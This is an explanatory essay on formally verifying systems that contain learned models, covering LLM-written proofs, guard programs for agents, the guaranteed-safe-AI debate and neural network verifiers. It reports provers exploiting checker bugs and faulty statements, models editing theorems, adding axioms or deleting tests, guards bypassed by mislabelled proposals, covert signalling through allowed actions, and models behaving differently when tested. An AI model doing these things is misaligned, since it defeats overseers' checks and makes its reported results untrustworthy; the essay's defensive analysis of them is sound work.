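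None of these studies tests verification conditions about finite sets and relations like those for Android permissions or the Chinese Wall policy. The graph theorems come closest, since a graph is essentially a relation between nodes and the project stores each node's neighbours as a finite set. A few of the Dafny programs also compute intersections or differences of lists. {log} would be a natural solver to try in place of CoqHammer, because the method of Zhang and colleagues works with any solver. Its counterexamples could help the model identify which hypothesis its lemma lacks, but Rocq's kernel could not check {log}'s results unless {log} also produced certificates.

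### Why an unreliable splitter is safe

Suppose a model proposes lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ for a goal G. The kernel accepts G only if it receives a proof of every lemma and a proof that the lemmas together imply G. If these proofs are valid, G is true, whether the lemmas came from an expert, a language model or a random text generator. The `assume` command in {log}-ITP is sound for the same reason. A false lemma may imply G, but a correct kernel will never accept a proof of that lemma.

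This argument covers the splitter but not the checker. A system that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes is, in effect, also searching for faults in the checker. Training makes this worse because it rewards the model for every accepted proof, including those that exploit a fault.

Something like this happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Rute (2025) reported on the forum for Lean users that at least three of its published proofs were invalid, one for a miniF2F problem and two for Putnam problems. The model had learned to use the tactic `apply?`, which leaves a gap, in a way that triggered a bug in Lean 4.9.0. As a result, Lean neither reported the gap nor passed the theorem to the kernel. The bug was in Lean's front end, which processes the user's code, and newer versions no longer have it. According to the original bug report in the Zulip Chat Archive, DeepSeek would have caught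 the problem by checking whether Lean had recorded the theorem.

*ProofGate* later audited 635 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover. It found no gaps and no axioms beyond a standard set that includes trust in Lean's compiler. The invalid miniF2F proof was presumably no longer in the collection by then. For proofs from a possibly dishonest source, Lean (2026) recommends a separate checking tool called comparator, and notes that a kernel bug fixed on 22 July 2026 did not affect this tool.

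### Proving the wrong theorem

Even a perfect kernel offers no protection if the model can change what the kernel checks. The simplest way to do this is to edit the theorem. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) guards against this by comparing the finished theorem with the original statement before it reports success. The definitions need the same protection. If a model could redefine *opens* as the empty relation, the rule that only *hr* members may open the payroll file would become trivially true without any change to its wording.

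A model can also add an axiom, but this is easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. Li and colleagues allow only three standard axioms and reject proofs that rely on Lean's compiler. In Dafny, the command `assume` has the same effect as an axiom. Faria and colleagues told their models not to use it, delete tests, or turn off the check that a program eventually stops. Without that check, a program that never finishes would satisfy any specification, because a Dafny specification describes what is true when a program finishes. Faria and colleagues still advise people to inspect the results.

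A weak specification is harder to detect because the proof is valid and complete. In one attempt to specify a search program, Claude wrote that if the result is −1 then x is not in the list, and that if the result is 0 or more then x is at that position. Both statements are correct, but neither covers a result of −2, so a program that always returned −2 would satisfy them.

Faria and colleagues caught this with tests that Dafny checks using only the specification, without the program's code. A test might assert that searching for 2 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3 gives position 1. The weak specification does not imply this, so the test fails. In seven of the 165 failed attempts they examined, the program was verified but its specification was too weak to pass the tests. The models' final specifications were equivalent to the experts' for 106 of the 110 programs. The other four guaranteed more than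 the experts' did, for instance by also covering empty lists, which is usually less dangerous than guaranteeing too little.

People make mistakes in formal statements too, and models can exploit them. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss a miniF2F problem whose Lean translation was wrong. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "proved" it, apparently by deriving a contradiction from the faulty hypotheses. Zhu suspects that the model learned during training to recognise such errors.

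A model should therefore be allowed to propose helper statements but not to change what the theorem means. In the birthday book, it could suggest D or any other extra invariant, because {log} would have to prove that every operation preserves it. It should not be able to change the initial state, the operations or F. These determine what the proof is about, and a person still has to read them.

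## Proving a system property without formalising the model inside it

Every part of the birthday book, from the initial state to the last operation, is a formula, so {log} can reason about the whole system. When a system contains a learned model, nobody can usefully write the model as a formula. Daggitt and colleagues avoid having to do so by proving the system property for every possible model that meets a certain condition, then separately showing that the actual model meets it.

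### The formula

They write the system as W(S(N)):

- N is the trained network, a function from inputs to outputs.
- S is the ordinary software around it, such as the code that reads a car's sensors, calls the network and passes the answer to the steering.
- W is a model of the world the software acts on, such as a rule for how wind and steering move the car.

The aim is to prove Φ(W(S(N))), where Φ is the system property, for example that the car never leaves the road. With the help of a component specification ψ, this splits into two subgoals:

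ψ(N)  ∧  ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

The left half is a claim about one trained network, N. The right half is a claim about every function f with the same kinds of input and output as N, so no weights appear in it. Since N is one such function, we can take f = N to get ψ(N) ⇒ Φ(W(S(N))). The left half gives ψ(N), so Φ(W(S(N))) follows.

In {log}-ITP, this would be `assume(ψ(N))`, followed by a `drop` of the definition of N, including all its weights. Only the name N and the hypothesis ψ(N) remain, so the rest of the proof works for any function that satisfies ψ.

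As with theorem T1, we can drop too much. If ψ is too weak, the right half is false, because some function satisfies ψ and still steers the car off the road, even if the actual network never would. If ψ is too strong, the network will violate it. Someone has to find a condition in between, and if the network violates even the weakest ψ that implies Φ, the system itself is faulty.

The split also saves work when a network is retrained. Daggitt and colleagues pointed out in their first work on this method that networks are often trained further as new data comes in. Each new version needs a new proof of ψ(N), but the right half stays valid as long as the software and the world model stay the same.

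In practice, the two halves need a further step between them. People want to state ψ in metres, but the car's software converts each sensor reading to a number between 0 and 1 before the network receives it, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues therefore add a lemma: if a network satisfies a condition ξ on the numbers it handles directly, then the network together with its conversions satisfies ψ. They call the lack of practical methods for proving such lemmas the embedding gap. A language model has the same gap, because one piece of code turns a request into a prompt and another turns the reply into an action. If that code treats a command quoted in the reply as a proposal, we learn little about the action from a condition on the reply.

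### A guard and three requests

The formula works for finite relations too. Suppose an office assistant receives three requests, r1, r2 and r3, each about a file. It can respond to each with *read* (show the file to the person who asked), *send* (email it outside the office) or *refuse*. The policy is a finite relation:

Allowed = {(r1, read), (r2, read), (r2, send), (r1, refuse), (r2, refuse), (r3, refuse)}

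A model M proposes the actions:

M = {(r1, send), (r2, read), (r3, send)}

A guard program carries out each proposal in Allowed and refuses all others. Since M ∩ Allowed = {(r2, read)}, the guard reads the file for r2 and refuses r1 and r3.

Other models may have several possible proposals for the same request, so the general definition needs some care. Let Blocked be the set of requests for which M contains a proposal outside Allowed, or no proposal at all. The pairs the guard may execute are then

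E = (M ∩ Allowed) ∪ (Blocked × {refuse})

If a model sometimes proposes *read* for r1 and sometimes *send*, E contains both (r1, read) and (r1, refuse).

Now take the claim that only allowed actions run, or E ⊆ Allowed. Because E is a union, the claim splits into two subgoals:

| Subgoal | Reason |
|---|---|
| M ∩ Allowed ⊆ Allowed | An intersection lies inside each of its sets |
| Blocked × {refuse} ⊆ Allowed | Allowed contains *refuse* for every request |

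Neither reason depends on what the model proposes, so ψ can be a condition that every model satisfies. With three requests and three actions there are nine pairs and 2⁹ = 512 possible relations M, and the two-line proof covers all of them. The same proof would work for a thousand requests. The proof assumes that every proposal in M belongs to the request that prompted it. The guard can ensure this by attaching the request's name to each proposal. If the model attached the name instead, it could answer r1 with a proposal labelled r2, and the guard would send out r2's file.

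The claim that r1 gets its file read is different. It means that E contains (r1, read) and no other pair beginning with r1. For the model above this is false, because the guard blocks *send* and refuses. The claim needs a condition on the model, and a suitable ψ is that M contains (r1, read) and no other pair beginning with r1. The proof again splits:

1. (r1, read) is in E. By ψ it is in M, and by the policy it is in Allowed.
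2. If (r1, a) is in E, then a = read. There are two cases.
   - The pair comes from M ∩ Allowed. Then it is in M, and ψ gives a = read.
   - The pair comes from Blocked × {refuse}. Then M has a forbidden proposal for r1 or none at all. But by ψ its only proposal is *read*, which the policy allows, so this case cannot occur.

Of the 512 relations, 64 satisfy this ψ. For each of the other 448, the guard will refuse r1 at least some of the time, so no weaker condition would do. If the claim is only that r1 sometimes gets its file read, it is enough that (r1, read) is in M, which holds for 256 relations.

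Both claims matter, since a guard that refuses everything satisfies the first. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes the same problem in an experiment with agents that carry out transactions. Intercepting most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. The survey calls this the verifier tax.

ψ can fail even for a language model that almost never misbehaves, because standard random sampling gives every token a probability above zero. The relation M then contains (r1, send), however unlikely the model is to propose it. A developer can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, which makes M a function, or by blocking every token that would lead to a forbidden reply. Otherwise ψ has to be a statement about probabilities.

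### Where ψ comes from

Engineers used this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to verify systems long before anyone put neural networks in them. They prove that a component guarantees some property under an assumption about the rest of the system, and then prove the assumption. According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), the main challenge is finding suitable assumptions and guarantees. Daggitt and colleagues expect this to take deep expertise in the subject but no new methods.

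A program can sometimes work out what the network must guarantee. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analyse a system without its vision network and compute the weakest condition on the network's outputs that guarantees the system property. In the office example, the result would be the set of 64 relations. They tried this method on a case from autonomous aircraft. Engineers can use the condition to monitor the network while it runs, or extract smaller specifications from the condition for training and testing.

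This helps most with components whose task nobody can define. No formula captures which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but one can write a formula for "the car does not hit anybody" given a model of where the car and the people are. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for safety proofs, makes this point. Starting from the whole system can therefore make specification easier, if somebody can write W.

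### Four ways to establish ψ

Once the right half of the formula has a proof, everything depends on ψ(N).

| Method | What it establishes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | ψ for every input | Few enough inputs, and the same output each time |
| Proof | ψ for every input in a stated range | A formula for ψ and a network that a verifier can handle |
| Enforcement | ψ for the model and its guard together | A check on every output, and something safe to do when the check fails |
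| Sampling | A limit on how often ψ fails | Independent trials on the kind of input that occurs in use |

Enumeration means running the model on every possible input. A model that decides on loans from 20 yes-or-no answers has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Checking them all at a millisecond each takes about 17 minutes, and the result is as conclusive as a proof. With 40 answers, the check would take 35 years. There are 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of a hundred word pieces, which is far too many to check.

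A neural network verifier can prove ψ for infinitely many inputs at once, such as all sensor readings between two limits. It only works on networks far smaller than a language model, and ψ must be a formula, which rules out conditions such as never deceiving anybody.

Enforcement puts a guard G around the model N so that ψ holds whatever the model does, which means proving ψ(G(N)) for every N. The office guard guarantees that "only allowed actions run". It can't guarantee that "r1 gets its file read" unless it reads the file without the model requesting it, and a guard that can produce the right response to every request makes the model unnecessary. Enforcement is therefore better suited to ruling out bad actions than to ensuring useful ones.

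This approach also needs a safe alternative. An office assistant can refuse to act, but a car at full speed has to keep steering. For such cases, Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a monitor that leaves the learned controller in charge as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. The monitor switches to the trusted controller just before such a recovery would become impossible. It only has to look a couple of steps ahead, but it needs a reliable world model to do so.

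The proof also covers only what passes through the guard. The guarantees in *Containment Verification* (2026) don't depend on the model's intentions, but they require every external effect of the agent to go through the verified boundary. The theorem is about a mathematical model of the code, so it can miss faults in the Python program that actually runs. It is also limited to properties of actions, their arguments and the system's state.

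The remaining option is to test the model on a sample of inputs. If it fails on a fraction p of them, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. In general, the upper bound after n such trials is about 3/n. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still fail about ten times a day if it handled 10,000 requests daily, and would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a task of 1,000 actions without a failure.

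Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, from which one could conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has more than a one-in-three chance of driving a million miles without one. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on its failure rate is about three per million miles.

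The calculation also holds only for the distribution of inputs in the test. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars, and the million miles would then be weak evidence about the next million. Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for inputs on which the model fails. If one message in a trillion makes the assistant misbehave, 3,000 random messages will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may find it. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also detect that it is in a test and behave differently there, and no number of similar trials would reveal this.

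### Whether such proofs can support a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to meet strict certification standards. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to meet similar standards, and argue that tests alone cannot show that they do. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a world model (W in the formula), a safety specification (Φ) and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. This definition allows the AI itself to remain a black box.

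They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Level 1 is ad hoc tests, level 4 is automated attacks on the system, and level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. In their view, strong guarantees start at level 8. Max Tegmark, one of the 17, went further in his talk *Provably Safe AI* and proposed outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

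The critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can supply W and Φ. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but this did not guarantee that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other 80 per cent.

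Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal methods, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that proving a system safe relative to a world model just moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

The dispute over machines that make DNA illustrates how much depends on the choice of Φ. Each side has a different guarantee in mind:

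| Guarantee | What the proof has to model |
|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine and its software |
| It makes no virus that can enter human cells | Also how viral proteins interact with the surface of a cell |
| It makes nothing that could harm people | Also the human body, and what people might do with the product |

Dickson attacks the last of these. He argues that predicting the harm from a new virus would take a simulation of the whole body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Steve Omohundro, another of the 17, replied that he and Tegmark had only meant the approved list, which a biosafety board would draw up. This proposal works like the office guard, with sequences in place of actions. The proof is feasible because the board deals with all the biology when it draws up the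 list, and the proof does not examine the list. But the position Dickson attacks does appear in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which gives the example of an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

Ammann, also a co-author of that paper, defends the middle row by arguing that a world model does not have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. Similarly, a machine could reject every sequence whose proteins might let a virus into a cell. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not need to simulate the human body. Verification tools for ordinary programs have long relied on this kind of over-approximation. However, a model that allows for too many possibilities will rule out nearly everything,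 and nobody has yet shown whether a biological model of this sort would avoid that.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others inspect them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI has to predict the world well before it can carry out dangerous plans, so accurate models must be possible by then. But the model inside such an AI could be as unreadable as the rest of it, and a safety case needs a model that people can check.

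They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and very accurate. They suggest allowing people to do anything within a certain set of behaviours and proving Φ for every possibility. This applies the "for every f" device to people instead of a network, and it has the same weakness, because fewer properties hold for every member of a larger set.

Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far beyond what verification tools can handle. Ammann largely agrees, and replies that the guarantees were never supposed to be about the weights of large models. So neither expects a proof of ψ(N) for a large model, and enforcement has to take its place.

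Enforcement still lets the model choose among the allowed actions, and it could use that choice to pass messages. The office policy permits three actions for r2, so each such request could carry about 1.6 bits to an accomplice who can see what the guard does. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This might suit a mathematical problem, but most office tasks have many acceptable answers.

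Ammann also writes that the approach is unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it, and that it fits power grids and supply chains better. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite general AI to argue that they are urgent. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the position paper was less than a year old. The objection about domains is harder to answer, because an assistant that reads arbitrary messages is in an open domain, where the provable claims are mostly that only allowed actions run.

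Some recent theorems set limits on any such programme. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no sound verifier can certify every safe case, however much computing power it has, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title. The limits matter less to an engineer, who needs a proof for only one system and can design that system to make the proof easy. Similarly, {log} proved 24 of the 27 Android properties even though the theory of finite relations is undecidable.

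### What became of the programme

Guaranteed safe AI got a serious trial in 2024, when ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, started a programme called Safeguarded AI with Dalrymple as its director. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through verified gatekeepers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

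The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so it no longer made sense to pay a team to develop specialised models for writing proofs. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections of power grids and water systems. The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves £18 million from machine learning to modelling and verification tools. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the plan starts with cybersecurity.

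In an earlier American military programme, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. The critics' objection is also weakest in software security, because W consists largely of other software.

The revised plan also concedes part of the critics' case. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the trusted base shrinks to the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit. The programme now funds tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when AI systems translate requirements from ordinary language into logic, the formulas are usually well formed but often don't match the requirement's meaning. The survey found demonstrated production use for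 only one approach, monitoring the agent as it runs, and its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

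## Proving what the system needs from a trained network

After proving that the system is safe with any function that satisfies ψ, we still have to show that the trained network N satisfies ψ. If ψ is a set of inequalities between numbers, a neural network verifier can often prove this. Like {log}, the verifier looks for a counterexample and splits the problem into cases when it can't solve it all at once.

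### Two units and one split

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function. Verifiers work best with the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A network with one input and two such units might compute

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1 for every x from −1 to 1. The simplest method computes the range of each unit's output from the range of its input. Since x lies between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does relu(−x), so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too weak, because the method bounds each unit separately even though both receive the same x and so can't both output 1.

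Splitting the range at x = 0 gives two subgoals:

| Subgoal | relu(x) | relu(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Each subgoal yields y ≤ 1, and together they cover every x, so the claim is true for infinitely many inputs.

Better bounds can sometimes make a split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Adding the lines for both units gives (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without a split. In larger networks such bounds are often too loose, so the leading verifiers combine them with splitting.

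### Branch and bound

The combined method is called branch and bound. It works roughly like this:

1. Compute bounds on the output. If they imply ψ, this case is finished.
2. If not, look for an input that violates ψ. If there is one, ψ is false.
3. Otherwise, pick a unit whose sum could be either positive or negative, and split the case in two. In one half the sum is at most 0 and the unit outputs 0. In the other it is at least 0 and the unit outputs the sum itself. Return to step 1 for each half.

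After enough splits, every unit in a case is either off or outputs its sum unchanged, so the network is a linear formula within that case. A solver for linear inequalities can then settle the case. With exact arithmetic, the method is a decision procedure for linear conditions on ReLU networks.

It can take a very long time, though, because each unit may double the number of cases. The networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have 300 units each and are a standard test for verifiers. In the worst case, a verifier would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) for one of these networks. The problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every network probably doesn't exist.

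Most runs are far from the worst case, because good bounds show that many units can't change sign and need no split. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, timed the verifier Marabou on a network with 32 ReLU units and one with 137. The extra 105 units multiply the worst case by about 4 × 10³¹, but Marabou averaged between five and six seconds on both. If a network has few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges, as in the example above, however many units there are.

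### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition gives the best picture of current limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 conditions and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, so language models can now help write the verifiers too.

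The success rate says little about networks in general, because the participants proposed the problems and voted on which to include in the main track. The networks also vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Condition to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a given box gets the right label |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is suitable in a given range of situations |
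| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to one pixel, several or all |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a tiny range of inputs leaves most units unable to change sign. In one set of problems, for example, a robot's camera moves by only a hundred-thousandth of a metre. Larger ranges cause difficulty even for networks trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 per cent of 60,000 problems on six such image classifiers, and on 14 per cent of those for the worst network. That network labels 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the label stable for only 60 per cent.

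Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. These figures don't show how many of the errors were false proofs, the dangerous kind. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to produce a certificate when it reports a proof.

### The car, from wind to steering

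The self-steering car from the introduction shows how a verifier's result fits into the proof of a whole system. The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it as long as its position, measured from the middle, is between −3 and 3. At every time step, the following happens:

```
wind      :=  wind + shift
position  :=  position + velocity + wind
reading   :=  position + error
velocity  :=  velocity + N(reading, previous reading)
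```

Here *velocity* is the car's sideways velocity, and N is the network, whose only inputs are the two latest sensor readings. The car starts in the middle of the road with no sideways velocity and no wind. The system property Φ is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 per step in either direction and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The wind itself can grow without limit.

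The proof needs the following component specification ψ. For all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25,

|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

where x is the current reading and y the previous one. In other words, the network's output must be within 1.25 of y − 2x. With perfect readings and a steady wind, an output of exactly y − 2x would put the car back in the middle of the road at the next step.

Daggitt and colleagues used a network with over 20,000 nodes in their first paper on the method, in 2022. Earlier proofs in Coq had dealt with networks of 10 or 20 nodes. To prove ψ, Vehicle turns its negation into two queries for Marabou. Marabou searches the permitted range for readings with N(x, y) + 2x − y ≥ 1.25 in the first query, and for readings with N(x, y) + 2x − y ≤ −1.25 in the second. It found no solution to either, so ψ holds.

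The rest is an induction on the number of time steps. Let the car's *aim* be position + velocity + wind, which is where the car will be at the next step if the wind doesn't change. A suitable invariant is that the aim is strictly between −2 and 2, the car is on the road, and the latest reading is within 0.25 of the car's position.

- At the start, everything is 0, so the invariant holds.
- The next position is the aim plus the wind shift. Since the aim is less than 2 from the middle and the shift is at most 1, the car stays less than 3 from the middle.
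- For the new aim, let p and p′ be the old and new positions, and e and e′ the sensor errors in the two readings. Both readings are within 3.25 of the middle, so ψ applies. It gives N(x, y) = y − 2x + r, where r is between −1.25 and 1.25, x = p′ + e′ and y = p + e. The old velocity plus the new wind is p′ − p, so the new aim is p′ + (p′ − p) + N(x, y). After substitution, the positions cancel and leave r + e − 2e′. This is less than 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2 in size, so the invariant still holds.

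The number in ψ also comes from this calculation. The road allows 3 units on either side, wind can account for 1, and sensor errors can account for 3 × 0.25, which leaves 1.25 for the network. On a narrower road or with a worse sensor, ψ would have to be stricter. If the sensor could be off by 0.7, this argument would fail for every network.

Because the proof uses induction, the result covers a drive of any length. According to Daggitt and colleagues, tools that automatically analyse a network together with its surroundings rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps.

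The task is so easy that the formula y − 2x would steer the car without any network, and the 2022 paper calls a network of this size "complete overkill". The researchers suggest a harder version in which the car must also pass certain points on the road. The network would then need more inputs, but Φ would stay the same.

### Four proof assistants

The first version of Vehicle worked only with Agda, a proof assistant popular among researchers in programming languages. The 2026 version also supports Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, a commercial system that banks use to verify financial software. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car theorem in all four. They needed only a modest amount of code for each:

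| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines for arrays of numbers (tensors) | 192 | 939 | 783, mostly existing | 1,055 |
| Other lines in the proof assistant | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Lines added to Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Checks the cached result | yes | yes | no | no |

By comparison, the parts of Vehicle that connect it to training software and verifiers total about 64,000 lines of code, which the four proof assistants can share.

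Some proof assistants suit this work better than others. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions there, which is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh. In Isabelle, Vehicle states ψ as an assumption of a named context rather than as an axiom for the whole development, so a reader can see which theorems rely on it.

### A drug dose that is never too high

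The car moves in steps, but many physical systems change continuously. Daggitt and colleagues therefore also used Rocq to verify a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose based on the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Φ is the property that the concentration stays within a safe limit at every moment, after any number of doses.

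The proof uses a standard model of how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes

D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

to the concentration, where V is the volume of blood and kₐ and kₑ are the rates of absorption and elimination. This contribution rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The condition ψ on the network is

current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit

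The proof is by induction on the number of doses. The device always waits at least until a dose has peaked before giving the next one, so when it gives a new dose, the contributions of all earlier doses can only fall. The total from then on can never exceed the concentration at that moment plus the peak of the new dose, and ψ keeps this sum below the limit.

Marabou can't calculate with exponentials, so the specification contains upper and lower bounds for them, which Rocq proves correct. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and uses large existing libraries for derivatives and limits. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe forever. They trained the network on ψ itself, and it is small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

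The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The body behaves like a single container of blood. More detailed models exist.
- Doses come at regular intervals, and never before the previous dose has peaked.
- The patient starts below the limit and stays within the ranges in the specification, such as an age from 18 to 89 and a temperature from 36.5 to 40 degrees.
- Somebody knows the patient's values of V, kₐ and kₑ. The Rocq proof works for any positive values with kₐ ≠ kₑ, but Marabou proves ψ only for the values it receives, so a patient with different values needs a new run.

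The theorem also doesn't show that the treatment works. Like the office guard that refuses every request, a network that always chose a dose of zero would be safe but useless, since it would satisfy ψ but give the patient no antibiotic.

### Reasons for keeping the network outside, and the price

Solvers for ordinary logic usually work from inside a proof assistant, but Daggitt and colleagues give six reasons for not doing the same with neural networks. First, the networks are too large and too varied. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training them, has about 3,500 operators, whereas earlier formalisations in proof assistants covered three. Second, if a network has many inputs, just translating ψ into queries may take too much computation for a proof assistant. Proof assistants also have no connection to training software or to the special chips on which such networks often run.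 Finally, code written in one proof assistant can't be used in others, and few machine learning engineers would agree to work in one.

The drawback is that the trusted base grows to include the verifier and Vehicle's compiler. The compiler translates ψ once for the verifier and once for the proof assistant, and if the two translations differed in meaning, Marabou would prove one condition and Rocq would assume another. Daggitt and colleagues consider this unlikely because Vehicle's language is very small. They also prove that the main step of the translation preserves meaning, but the proof is not machine-checked and assumes that Vehicle's type checker works correctly.

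Vehicle also gives up some assurance by not repeating the verifier's work. Verifying a large network can take hours or days, but people who use a proof assistant recheck their proofs all the time. So Vehicle caches the verifier's answer with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. When Agda or Rocq checks the proof, Vehicle compares the fingerprint with the current file and accepts the stored answer if they match. This detects when somebody has retrained the network without verifying it again, but it can't detect an error in the stored answer or a car that runs a different file. There is no such check in Isabelle or Imandra, so the user has to keep track of which network the proof is about.

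### Checking Marabou's work

As with logical solvers, a certificate can remove the need to trust the verifier. When Marabou proves a condition, its certificate is a tree that records every split and, at the end of each branch, a list of numbers showing that the remaining linear constraints contradict each other.

The two-unit network makes a good example. Suppose the query is whether y can reach 1.5. In the branch where x ≥ 0, y equals x, so the constraints include:

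```
y − 1.5 ≥ 0      the query
1 − x   ≥ 0      the input range
x − y   = 0      the network in this branch
```

Adding the three lines gives −0.5 ≥ 0, which is impossible. In general, one has to multiply each line by a suitable number before adding, and the certificate lists these numbers. By Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, such numbers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them takes a lot of work. The checker also has to confirm that the two halves of every split cover all possibilities.

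Marabou already had such a checker in C++, but nobody had proved that program correct, and it used rounded arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra with exact arithmetic, and proved that if it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. They then ran both checkers on 456 certificates:

| | Collision avoidance (137 ReLU units) | Robot navigation (32 ReLU units) |
|---|---|---|
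| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified checker in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

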